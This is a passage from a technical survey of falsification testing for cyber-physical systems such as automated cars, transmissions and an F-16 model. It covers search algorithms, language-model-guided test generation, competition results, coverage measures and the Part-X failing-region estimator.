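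Control points work for pedal inputs but not for camera images, because the images depend on where the car is and a tester cannot choose them in advance. Elimelech and colleagues recommend describing the environment instead, for example by the position of every obstacle, and letting the simulator produce the sensor data. However, many search methods require a fixed number of continuous values, and the number of pedestrians in a scene can vary.

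### Keeping the tests realistic

A search for failures can use any behavior the test setup allows, even if it is unrealistic. If a tester makes a pedestrian's walking speed piecewise constant, the pedestrian can jump from 0 to 4 m/s in an instant, and the search will probably find collisions that depend on this. It is better to search over the pedestrian's acceleration and let the simulator compute the speed. At 2 m/s², the pedestrian takes two seconds to reach 4 m/s from standing still.

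Inputs that are reasonable on their own can also be unrealistic in combination. The transmission benchmark allows full throttle and full braking at the same time, and the hand-written hint that the tool ATheNA uses for first gear combines maximum braking with a partly open throttle. A counterexample that uses both pedals at once may reveal a real fault in the gear logic, but few drivers would trigger it.

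Some collisions are unavoidable. A car that is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs ten metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out six metres ahead, the car will hit them at about 6.3 m/s, whatever its software does. These are the easiest failures to find, so a search may return little else. The tester can exclude them by setting a minimum distance between the car and the pedestrian when the pedestrian steps out. If the car is allowed 0.1 seconds to react, that minimum is 11 metres.

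In more complicated scenes, the tester can replay each counterexample with a reference driver that knows every true position and brakes as soon as the pedestrian comes into view. If the reference driver also crashes, braking alone could not have prevented the collision. The tester should keep these cases in a separate list, because the car might have avoided the crash by approaching a row of parked vans more slowly. The tester should write down the exclusion rules before the search begins, because it is too easy to dismiss an awkward failure as unrealistic afterwards.

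### A Bayesian optimisation loop

Bayesian optimisation uses extra computation to choose each test, which makes sense when simulations are slow. It predicts the score of every untested input from the scores so far and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

Suppose a tester varies only a pedestrian's walking speed, x, from 0 to 4 m/s. Two simulations have given a score of 3 at 1 m/s and a score of 1 at 3 m/s. The loop then has four steps.

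**Fit a model.** A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function. It assumes that the scores at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution and that nearby inputs have similar scores. Here the tester assumes a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 2, and a correlation of exp(−(x − x′)²/2) between the scores at x and x′. Speeds 1 m/s apart then have a correlation of 0.61, and speeds 3 m/s apart have a correlation of 0.01. Let y be the list of scores so far, R the table of correlations between the tested inputs, and r the list of correlations between x and each tested input. The predicted score at x has

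mean μ = 2 + rᵀR⁻¹(y − 2) and variance σ² = 4(1 − rᵀR⁻¹r).

**Choose the next test.** The best score so far is 1. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new test would beat it, counting zero if it does not:

EI = (1 − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (1 − μ)/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Three of the candidates are:

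| Walking speed (m/s) | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.49 |

A speed of 4 m/s has the highest expected improvement in the range because its predicted score is low and its uncertainty is large.

**Simulate.** Suppose the run at 4 m/s scores 1.8, so the car passes.

The program adds this result to the data and refits the model. The highest expected improvement is now 0.19, at about 2.4 m/s. If the next simulation scores −0.3, the tester has a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the loop continues until the budget runs out.

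The method assumes that the score varies fairly smoothly. Elimelech and colleagues note that performance can drop sharply on complex requirements, whose scores may not vary this way, and Kötz and colleagues add that the method scales poorly as the number of inputs grows. It is most useful with perhaps a dozen inputs, a fairly smooth score and simulations that take minutes or hours.

### Random search, annealing and CMA-ES

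Other methods choose the next test without predicting its score. Random search is the simplest. If a fraction q of the test space fails, random search needs 1/q simulations on average to find a failure, regardless of the number of inputs. Its tests don't depend on each other, so they can run on hundreds of computers at once. Every search should be compared with this baseline, because a more complex method is only justified if it does better.

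Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current input and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A change that raises the score by 2 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 2 but only a 2% chance at T = 0.5. The search can therefore leave a poor region early on and settle later. ATheNA uses this method, which is easy to set up but needs many simulations one after another.

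CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of inputs from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best. It also stretches the distribution in directions that led to improvement. For example, if more throttle and less braking together lower the score, later groups will vary the two together. ForeSee uses CMA-ES because its developers found that it outperformed other optimisers. It suits problems with dozens of continuous inputs and enough time for hundreds or thousands of simulations. Because it uses only the ranking, the units of the overall score don't matter, but if the inputs all score the same, the ranking provides no direction for the search.

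### Building a run step by step

The methods so far fix the whole input before the simulation starts. Tree search chooses the disturbances one step at a time, and can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known version, chooses the branch with the highest value of

average reward + c√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the current point, n is the number of times the search has tried that branch, and c sets how much it favours branches it has rarely tried.

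This is useful when danger builds up gradually, as when a pedestrian hesitates and then turns back. The simulator must be able to return to an earlier state, by saving it or replaying the same disturbances. Elimelech and colleagues point out that methods that grow a tree of partial runs suit safety requirements better than requirements to reach a goal. Their own method keeps complete runs, makes a small change to the environment, and simulates again only from where that change matters. It outperformed the alternatives they tried on a simulated car that used a neural network to avoid obstacles.

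Adaptive stress testing also works step by step, but it looks for likely failures. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, chooses the disturbances. In its basic form, the reward has two parts:

- At every step, the program receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends without a failure, it pays a large penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian.

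The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the failing run with the highest reward is the most likely failure. In the left-turn example from Corso and Kochenderfer, one medium slowdown lowers the reward by 4.6, while three major slowdowns lower it by 20.7 in total. The program therefore ranks a collision that needs only the medium slowdown above one that needs all three major slowdowns.

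Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others developed the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They could not access their simulator's internal state, so the tree search controlled the seeds of its random number generator and replayed them to return to an earlier point in a simulation. The search found simulated encounters that ended in near mid-air collisions. A later version ran two simulators side by side and searched for encounters in which the ACAS X prototype failed but TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, succeeded. This comparison is useful for any software update, because a new version can be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not.

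In the crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it used fewer calls to the simulator. However, deep reinforcement learning has to train a neural network during the search, which can take many runs.

CRLFal, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, reduces that burden by giving the learner more frequent feedback. One of its networks chooses the next input from the system's current outputs, and another estimates how much reward will follow. After each step, a monitor calculates how much the behaviour so far contributes to a violation, so the learner does not have to wait until the end of the run. With a limit of 100 simulations per trial, CRLFal found violations of 15 of the 16 requirements for the transmission and the five cars in all ten trials, and of the other in eight. It averaged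 between four and 53 simulations, depending on the requirement.

### Learning a model of the system

When one simulation takes hours, it can pay to build a surrogate, a fast approximate model of the system, and search that instead. The loop has four steps:

1. Run the real system a few times and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Search the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement.
3. Run that input on the real system.
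4. If the real system passes, add the run to the data, improve the surrogate and search again.

Mistakes in the surrogate waste time but cannot produce a false counterexample, because the real system always has the final word.

ARIsTEO fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. FReaK describes the system with up to 20 extra quantities whose changes are approximately linear, then calculates which input should give the lowest score. FReaK was the outstanding tool in the competition covered by *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Its results show that a good surrogate can make up for an unfavourable choice of inputs. With free-form inputs, it found a violation of the first-gear rule in all ten trials, using about nine simulations on average, whereas random search found a violation in one trial.

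Kötz and colleagues train a neural network to predict how fast the system's state changes, turn the network into an explicit formula, and use an optimiser to find inputs that push the formula's predictions towards a violation. They tested the method on a system in which a neural network controller holds a magnet above a coil. The method found violations of two requirements within four iterations in every run, and of a third in six runs out of ten. They chose this system partly because it has no sudden changes of mode, so the results may not carry over to a car that shifts gears. They also did not count failures found when the optimiser had not finished properly. This is fair when comparing methods, but a tester should keep every input that makes the real system fail, however the search found it.

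FalCAuN uses black-box checking to learn a different kind of model, a state diagram. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) improved the step that looks for differences between the diagram and the real system. If the diagram meets the requirement, the tool uses the robustness score to concentrate on inputs that might make the real system violate it. The diagram does not depend on the requirement, so the tool can reuse it, which is useful to a tester with dozens of requirements for one system. The method's weakness is that it must round inputs, outputs and times coarsely to keep the diagram small.

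### Asking a language model

An engineer who wants a car to exceed 120 knows to press the throttle without running an optimiser, and language models can supply this kind of common sense. LLM-Falsifier, built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, gives a model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests, with their scores, some of the outputs, and the moment that determined each score. For the near miss in the speed test, that moment was at 20 seconds, when the car was doing 119.6. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats.

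With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the tool ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition results. The ranking was by number of successful trials, then by average number of simulations. On six requirements, including the speed limit, the first input gpt-5-mini suggested was a counterexample in every trial.

To find out what helped, the team also tried simpler prompts with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, the model found a violation of the speed limit in nine of ten trials, after 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" and the requirement itself, the model found one in all ten trials, after an average of 1.4 simulations. On one requirement for the five cars, however, the same change cut the successes from ten to five and raised the average from 12 simulations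 to 59.

First-try success is nearly impossible for purely numerical methods on some requirements, but not on all of them, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue it is. FReaK also needed only one simulation for the requirement that an F-16 must not hit the ground. On one of the magnet requirements, gpt-5-nano succeeded on its first try even without being given any names or the requirement, so a default guess must have been enough.

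With gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the rules about first and fourth gear, the more lenient of two similar magnet rules, or a requirement about pressure in a steam condenser. On the stricter magnet rule, it succeeded in one of ten trials, after 97 simulations, while random search succeeded in every trial after about 39. With the open-source model gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of the fourth-gear rule in one of ten trials. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per trial, while the competition tools were allowed 1,500, so it might have succeeded in more trials with a higher limit.

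The choice of inputs may explain the gear results better than any weakness in the model's reasoning. LLM-Falsifier used smooth inputs, and random search also did badly with those. GLLMPro, a similar tool based on GPT-5, used piecewise-constant inputs in the 2026 competition and violated both gear rules in all ten trials. But it needed 36 simulations for first gear and 161 for fourth, compared with about 20 and 48 for random search. Knowing what a throttle does helps little when the outcome depends on the details of the gear logic.

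Language models are a good choice when the inputs have meaningful names and simulations are slow. In LLM-Falsifier, gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per test on the transmission, which would be wasteful if a simulation took only one second. Both tools used models from 2025, and newer models will probably do better.

### The 2026 competition

Most of the tools make random choices, so the competition uses ten trials per requirement, each with up to 1,500 simulations. Teams run the experiments on their own computers and submit the inputs that caused violations. An independent program then checks that each input is within the allowed range, that it violates the requirement, and that the reported score agrees with the verdict. The program cannot yet check every benchmark.

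The table shows some of the 2026 results for piecewise-constant inputs. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
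| First gear lasts 2.5 seconds | 10 (21) | 10 (34) | 10 (10) | 10 (41) | 10 (36) |
| If engine below 3000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Gap between last two cars keeps returning to 15 or more | 10 (12) | 0 | 10 (15) | 10 (4) | 10 (1) |
| Pacemaker keeps a normal number of beats | 6 (576) | 0 | 10 (201) | – | 10 (5) |

Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, and the results support that decision. ForeSee did well at finding violations of the speed limit, where random search found none. But ForeSee found no violations of the gap requirement, while random search needed only about 12 simulations to find one. A tester who relied on ForeSee alone could have wrongly concluded that the system always kept a safe gap.

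The averages leave out unsuccessful trials, which makes unreliable tools look faster than they are. ForeSee's eight successes on the speed limit took an average of 473 simulations each, but its two failures used another 3,000. It therefore ran about 850 simulations for every counterexample, which is a better figure for planning a test budget.

Ψ-TaLiRo had a tighter simulation limit than the others. Its 1,500 simulations were shared across all of a model's requirements, and the transmission model has ten requirements. Its figures also date from 2025, because its team submitted no new results.

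A failure can exist even when a strong group of tools doesn't find it. No tool in the 2026 competition violated the steam condenser requirement, but FReaK, which did not take part that year, had violated it in all ten trials in 2025. For another benchmark, SB2, no tool found a counterexample in either year, and it is not clear whether one exists.

Given these results, a tester should start with methods that take little compute: a few hundred random inputs and corners of the input space, in two input shapes, and a handful of suggestions from a language model. If the system passes all of these tests, CMA-ES or reinforcement learning is a reasonable next step when simulations are fast, and Bayesian optimisation or a surrogate when they are slow. Using two methods that work in different ways is safer than running one method for twice as many simulations.

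### Hand-tuning and prior knowledge

Competition results can make a tool look more efficient than it would be on a new system. ATheNA's developers wrote a separate hint for every requirement. FlexiFal, which uses a decision tree as its surrogate, needs an initial set of simulations. Its developers tried to find the smallest set that worked by trial and error, and the reported figures do not include the simulations this took. The competition requires settings to be "reasonable" and not to rely on knowledge of the solution, but leaves the judgement to common sense.

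This is legitimate in a real project, where engineers should use everything they know. But they should count the simulations they run for tuning and should not expect the published averages to apply to their own system.

Another problem is that a language model's training data may include inputs known to violate the transmission benchmark's requirements. The benchmark has been public since 2015, and the competition reports describe such inputs, including the throttle settings in ATheNA's hints. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss this possibility among their limitations. Memory is not needed to explain the speed limit result, since anyone who knows what a throttle does would choose the same input. The failures on the gear rules also count against simple recall, because the hints for those rules were public too.

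A tester can check for prior knowledge by changing the numbers in a requirement so that a remembered answer no longer works, or by using a private model that has never been online. Renaming the inputs is a weaker check because it also removes the meaning the language model is supposed to use.

### Searching a system with a vision network

A camera makes the search much harder. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, and changing them at random produces noise rather than road scenes. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, divide the problem into a search over the car's motion and a search over the images. They tested the approach on a simulated emergency braking system. Radar measures the distance to an obstacle within 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on a network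 that decides whether the camera image contains a car. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the network with a perfect one and find the starting speeds and distances at which the car still crashes. The network is not to blame for these crashes.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong and find the crashes again.
3. Take the starting conditions under which the car is safe with the perfect network but crashes with the wrong one. Only in this region of uncertainty can the network make the difference.
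4. Test the real network alone on images that match those conditions, without simulating the car.
5. When the network makes a mistake, run the whole system with that image to see whether the mistake causes a crash.

For the fourth step, the team described each image by three numbers: the obstacle's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. They took 1,000 samples, spaced more evenly than random points. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, often missed a car in the middle of the road but recognised it in either lane.

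One mistake of this kind led to a crash in a run with a starting speed of 25 mph, a dark image and an obstacle 40 metres ahead in the middle of the road. The score of −24.60 is the smallest distance to the obstacle, so the simulated car must have driven through it and ended up 24.6 metres beyond. The score confirms the collision but gives little indication of how severe it would be. In another failing case, moving the obstacle to the side of the road was enough for the network to detect it and the car to stop in time.

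Many of the networks' mistakes did no harm. Starting at 25 mph and 45 metres away, the car still stopped with more than seven metres to spare. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than five metres away, but at that distance the system used only the radar. Testing the network alone would have counted these mistakes as failures, and searching the whole system without dividing the problem would have taken far more simulations.

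However, the region of uncertainty can be too small, because a network that is sometimes right may behave worse than one that is always wrong. For example, if the network detects the obstacle, loses it and detects it again, the brakes may switch on and off in a way that wouldn't happen if it were always right or always wrong. A network that outputs a position also has many ways to be wrong, so there is no single worst version to test. Testers should therefore also run some full simulations outside the region. The search covers only the three properties that the team chose to vary, so it would not reveal a problem with rain or an unusual vehicle.

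In a second experiment, the team generated the images with a driving simulator and found cases in which the car hit a cow that its network had failed to recognise. The later VERIFAI toolkit, which Dreossi and Seshia helped to build, searches over descriptions of whole scenes and can add the images that caused failures to the network's training data. Engineers should keep some of these images out of training, because a network trained on every known failure will pass the old tests even if it still makes the same kind of mistake on new images.

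## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

A good falsification method moves quickly towards low scores, so most of its tests end up close together. This is a problem only when it finds no failure, because the tester then has thousands of passed tests from a few parts of the test space and very few from the rest. *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022), a thesis on search methods, notes that when a search of a black box finds no failure, the tester can often conclude nothing about the system. Tests spread over the whole space give better evidence about the system but take longer to find a rare failure. A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between the two approaches, and needs some measure of how much of the space the tests have covered.

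### How many tests would cover the space

No finite set of tests can clear an arbitrary black box, as the combination lock showed. The number becomes finite if the tester can assume a limit on how fast the score changes. Scale each of the d test parameters to run from 0 to 1, so that the test space is a unit cube, and let the distance between two inputs be the largest difference in any one parameter. Write g(x) for the robustness score of the run that input x produces, and suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L:

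|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Unlike the L in the earlier safe-radius calculation, which compared trajectories, this L also includes how strongly the system responds to a change of input.

By the same argument as for the safe radius, if a test at x scores at least r, no input within r/L of x is a counterexample. With this distance, the inputs within r/L of x form a cube with sides of 2r/L and a volume of (2r/L)ᵈ. The whole space has a volume of 1. If the tester can count only on scores of at least r, ruling out failure everywhere therefore takes about

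(L/2r)ᵈ

tests, arranged in a regular grid. With L = 10 and r = 0.5, each test clears a cube with sides of 0.1:

| Parameters | Tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 10 | 10 billion | 317 years |

The number of tests needed depends as much on the margin as on the number of parameters. If every test in ten dimensions scored at least 2.5, each would rule out failures throughout a cube with sides of 0.5, and 1,024 tests would be enough. But the tester learns r only by running the tests, and a single near miss lowers it for the whole grid. The partitioning methods described below need fewer tests because they use large cubes where scores are high and small ones where they are low.

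### When the Lipschitz constant is a guess

Testers cannot derive the Lipschitz constant L of a black box from its equations. They can estimate it from the steepest slope between any two tests, which is the largest value of |g(x) − g(x′)| divided by the distance between x and x′. The true L is at least this large, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

Suppose the true L is 10 but the steepest slope in the data is 5. With r = 0.5, a tester who uses the observed slope calculates that each test clears a cube with sides of 0.2, and so runs 125 tests to cover the space in three dimensions. Each test actually clears a cube with sides of 0.1, so the tests cover only one eighth of the space. In ten dimensions, the same mistake reduces coverage to less than 0.1%. Every test passes and the calculation still gives full coverage, but the true score halfway between two adjacent tests that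 both score 0.5 could be as low as −0.5.

Some systems have no finite L because the score can jump, as it does for the first-gear rule or when a detector loses a pedestrian. A tester can look for jumps by running pairs of tests closer and closer together, starting near the lowest scores. If the score is smooth, the slope between the two tests levels off. Across a jump of size 1, the slope is 10 at a distance of 0.1, 100 at 0.01 and 1,000 at 0.001. If the slope keeps growing, the covering calculation does not apply there.

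Doubling the estimate of L as a precaution multiplies the number of tests by 2ᵈ, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions, and the doubled estimate is still an assumption. Using gray-box knowledge is better. For example, a limit on the car's acceleration can bound the effect of some parameters.

### Dispersion and star discrepancy

Dispersion is the distance from the emptiest point of the test space to its nearest test. It connects directly to the covering calculation: if L times the dispersion is no more than the lowest score, there is no counterexample. Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be too pessimistic, since one gap determines it. They describe an average version that uses a grid of n points with spacing δ:

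coverage = 1 − (1/n) × Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ,

where dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses this type of measure to compare methods.

The coverage percentage depends heavily on the grid spacing, so it can't be interpreted unless the spacing is also reported. For example, if one parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and is tested at 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the dispersion is 0.5, which is the distance from 1 to the nearest test. For these tests, the average measure gives 48% coverage on a grid with a spacing of 0.25, but 31% with a spacing of 0.125.

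Star discrepancy measures how evenly tests are spread rather than the gaps between them. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the share of tests inside a box and the box's share of the volume. One minus this number serves as a coverage measure. *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dang) gives values for three sets of 100 points. Points from an ordinary random number generator had a discrepancy of 0.1, while Halton and Faure sequences, which are designed to place points evenly and take no extra effort to use, had about 0.05.

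A low discrepancy is weak evidence of good coverage in high dimensions. A discrepancy of 0.05 still allows an empty box with 5% of the parameter space's volume. If the box has equal sides, each side spans 22% of a parameter's range in two dimensions and 74% in ten. With ten parameters, the tests could therefore miss every case in which all of them are in the lower 74% of their ranges.

The measure also takes a lot of computation. *Computing Star Discrepancies with Numerical Black-Box Optimization Algorithms* (2023) calculates it exactly for at most 50 points in 10 dimensions and 10 points in 15 dimensions. For larger sets, the paper computes a lower bound on the discrepancy. A coverage figure based on that bound will overstate the coverage.

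For long runs, testers sometimes measure coverage of the system's states instead of its inputs. Many states may be unreachable, however, so coverage can be low even when testing is perfect.

### Counting combinations and driving scenarios

Combinatorial testing divides each parameter into a few settings and requires every combination of a small number of settings, such as every pair, to appear in at least one test. Ten parameters with five settings each have almost ten million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs. Each test contains 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all.

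Covering every pair of settings works if failures depend on two settings at a time. The known way to break the transmission's speed limit combines six extreme settings, so a test suite could cover every pair without including that combination. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the criticism that combinatorial methods have no systematic way to decide what level of coverage is meaningful.

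Autonomous-driving companies usually count categories that an engineer would recognise, such as "unprotected left turn, at night, with a cyclist". *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, of situations inside and outside the vehicle, and of requirements. These counts expose omissions well because an empty category is easy to see and fill. But a category counts as covered after one passed test, however much the situations within it vary.

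The count can also be wrong if the simulator doesn't produce the scene the tester asked for. This is particularly a problem with world models, AI systems that generate the scene as the car drives through it. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tester who requests a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles. They therefore count separately the categories requested, those that appeared, and those with valid evidence, excluding duplicates and simulator errors. If a campaign requests 100 categories, 84 appear and 60 have valid evidence, its coverage is 60%. In their main experiment, the simulator fully realised 304 of 360 requests.

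### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, in its original form, is the share of a neural network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure which lines of code have run. Measuring neuron coverage requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on closed software.

Neuron coverage, the basic measure, is too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and notes that further tests can still uncover unusual behaviour.

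Later versions have other faults. Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading one, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers NLC, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to tell when to stop.

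There is little sign that neuron coverage measures detect errors. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several on transformer language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. The measures were better at detecting diversity, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 set-ups on one test and 30 of 33 on another. Pedestrian detectors may behave differently, but a safety case should not use neuron coverage as evidence that a detector is reliable.

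### Part-X: mapping the failing region

None of these measures, except dispersion with a known L, says how much of the space might fail. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, present an algorithm that estimates this share, which they call the falsification volume. It works as follows:

1. Treat the whole test space as one box. Run some tests in it, fit a Gaussian process to the scores, and add tests where the model predicts improvement.
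2. Use the model to predict the lowest and highest scores in the box, allowing for uncertainty. If even the lowest is above zero, mark the box as passing. If even the highest is below zero, mark it as failing.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen parameter and repeat from step 1 in each half.
4. Keep adding a few tests to the marked boxes, and reopen a box if new results contradict its mark.
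5. Stop when the budget runs out or every box is either marked or too small to cut.

Using a separate model for each box helps when the score jumps, because a jump between two boxes does not distort either model. The error bounds still assume that the score is smooth within each piece, that the Gaussian process has the right settings, and that the first few tests give a model good enough to pass a statistical check.

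Part-X did well on a problem with three parameters, the starting angles of a simulated F-16 that must avoid hitting the ground. Pedrielli and colleagues ran it 50 times at each of several starting altitudes:

| Starting altitude (feet) | Runs that found a failure | Estimated failing share (per million) | Upper bound (per million) | Lowest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 687 | 702 | −38.5 |
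| 2,338.4 | 4 | 3.3 | 9.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | +0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 | +11.6 |

At 2,300 feet, random sampling gave 679 per million, which is very close. At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found failures that 250,000 random simulations missed. But its estimate is almost the same at 2,338.5 feet, where no run found a failure, so the tester cannot tell from a tiny estimate whether failures exist. The lowest score is more informative. In the worst run at 2,338.5 feet, the aircraft cleared the ground by less than an inch, whereas at 2,350 feet it always cleared the ground by more than 11 feet.

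### An upper bound of zero

The results are much worse on some of the competition benchmarks. Khandait and colleagues published 95% confidence bounds from Part-X but did not analyse them in depth. Each trial had up to 2,000 simulations. The table compares the bounds with random search results for piecewise-constant inputs.

| Requirement | Part-X trials that found a failure | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Failures in random search |
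|---|---|---|---|
| CC4: the last two cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8, for five seconds at a time | 0 of 10 | 0.00 to 0.00 | none in 15,000 |
| CCx: neighbouring cars stay more than 7.5 apart for 50 seconds | 10 of 10 | 0.00 to 0.00 | about 1 in 1,400 |
| Second gear lasts 2.5 seconds | 10 of 10 | 0.00 to 0.00 | about 1 in 74 |
| CC1: the gap between the last two cars never exceeds 40 | 10 of 10 | 28% to 89% | about 1 in 16 |

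On CC4, Part-X found no failures and gave an upper bound of zero. But ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of ten trials, after an average of 523 and 44 simulations respectively, and the competition's checking program confirmed them.

CCx is a clearer contradiction, because Part-X found failures in every trial and still gave an upper bound of zero. Rounding can't explain the zero, because the competition report gives bounds as small as 0.000027 for other requirements, and random search suggests a failing share of about 0.0007. On CC1 the error goes the other way, and the lower bound is more than four times the failing share that random search suggests.

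Part-X calculates the bounds from its fitted models rather than from a count of failures, and it had very little data for fitting them on the five-car benchmark, where each test input consists of 40 numbers. It needed at least 20 tests to fit a model in each box, so 2,000 tests were enough for at most 100 boxes. Six rounds of halving produce 64 boxes, each of which still covers the full range of at least 34 of the 40 numbers. A model fitted to so few points can treat a failing test as a tiny dip in a region that otherwise passes. Part-X then measures the failing region by checking the model at random points, and probably none of them land in the dip. Repeating the trial doesn't correct this error if it occurs every time.

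Even a correct volume near zero does not rule out failing inputs. At 2,300 feet, the volume is 0.07% and failing inputs certainly exist. Pedrielli and colleagues write at one point that the volume can be interpreted as the probability that a failing input exists, but in this case that probability is 1.

The failing volume is also different from the probability of failure on the road. For the transmission's speed limit, Part-X found failures in all ten trials and put the failing share of the test space at no more than 0.06%. This failure takes up little of the space because it needs several extreme values at once, but a driver joining a motorway might well cause it by flooring the throttle. The share depends on the ranges that the tester chose, so doubling the range of ten parameters can make the same failing region's share 1,024 times smaller.

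The map of boxes is still useful for choosing the next tests. Khandait suggests searching more exhaustively in the regions where the model's predicted probability of failure is highest, even if no test has failed there yet.

### Dividing a simulation budget

One way to combine spread and search is to divide the space into boxes and give each a share of the next tests. Dang calculates two shares for each box, one that favours poor coverage and one that favours low scores, and combines them with a weight w between 0 and 1:

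share = w × (coverage share) + (1 − w) × (low-score share).

Suppose three boxes have coverage of 90%, 60% and 50%. Their uncovered parts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so these are their coverage shares. If the typical low scores in the boxes are 1, 4 and 4, the low-score shares are proportional to 1, ¼ and ¼, or about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With w = 0.5 and a total of 300 simulations, the boxes get 115, 85 and 100.

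Dang used this kind of global search to choose starting points for CMA-ES. On a powertrain benchmark, the combination found a failure from all four random seeds, while CMA-ES alone ran out of time on all four. On an industrial fuel-control model, the combination succeeded with three of four seeds under one way of dividing the space and with only one under another. Plain random sampling also succeeded with three. The method helps, but not reliably enough to replace separate random tests.

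No theorem gives the best split for an unknown system. A workable rule is to choose the smallest failing share q that the spread tests should be likely to hit, and draw 3/q random tests, up to half of the budget. If a share q of the space fails, the chance that all of these tests miss it is about 5%. Most of the remainder goes to search, with some held back to follow up on the results. For 10,000 simulations and q = 0.1%, this gives:

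- **Spread:** 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the whole test space.
- **Search:** 6,000 simulations, in four runs of 1,500, using at least two methods and starting from low scores in different parts of the space.
- **Follow-up:** 1,000 simulations for empty categories and for pairs of close tests around the lowest scores.

With only 2,000 simulations, the limit of half the budget allows 1,000 spread tests, and the tester has to accept a q of 0.3%.

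The competition results show why both of the larger parts are necessary. ForeSee never found a violation of one gap requirement that random search violated easily. On CC4 the results were reversed, and ForeSee found a violation in 80% of its 1,500-simulation trials. If four independent runs each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The tester should record the results of the spread tests separately from those of the search. Both sets count towards dispersion, which depends only on where the tests are. But only the random tests can support an estimate of the share of inputs that fail, because the search chose its inputs for their low scores.

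### When to stop, and signs of stopping too early

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed experts at nine companies that work on autonomous driving, and none reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. They described using requirements, coverage figures, accumulated mileage and engineering experience, and some said that time and resources influenced how much they tested. The practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* also found it hard to set coverage targets, and that paper included only one study on the completeness of testing for end-to-end driving systems.

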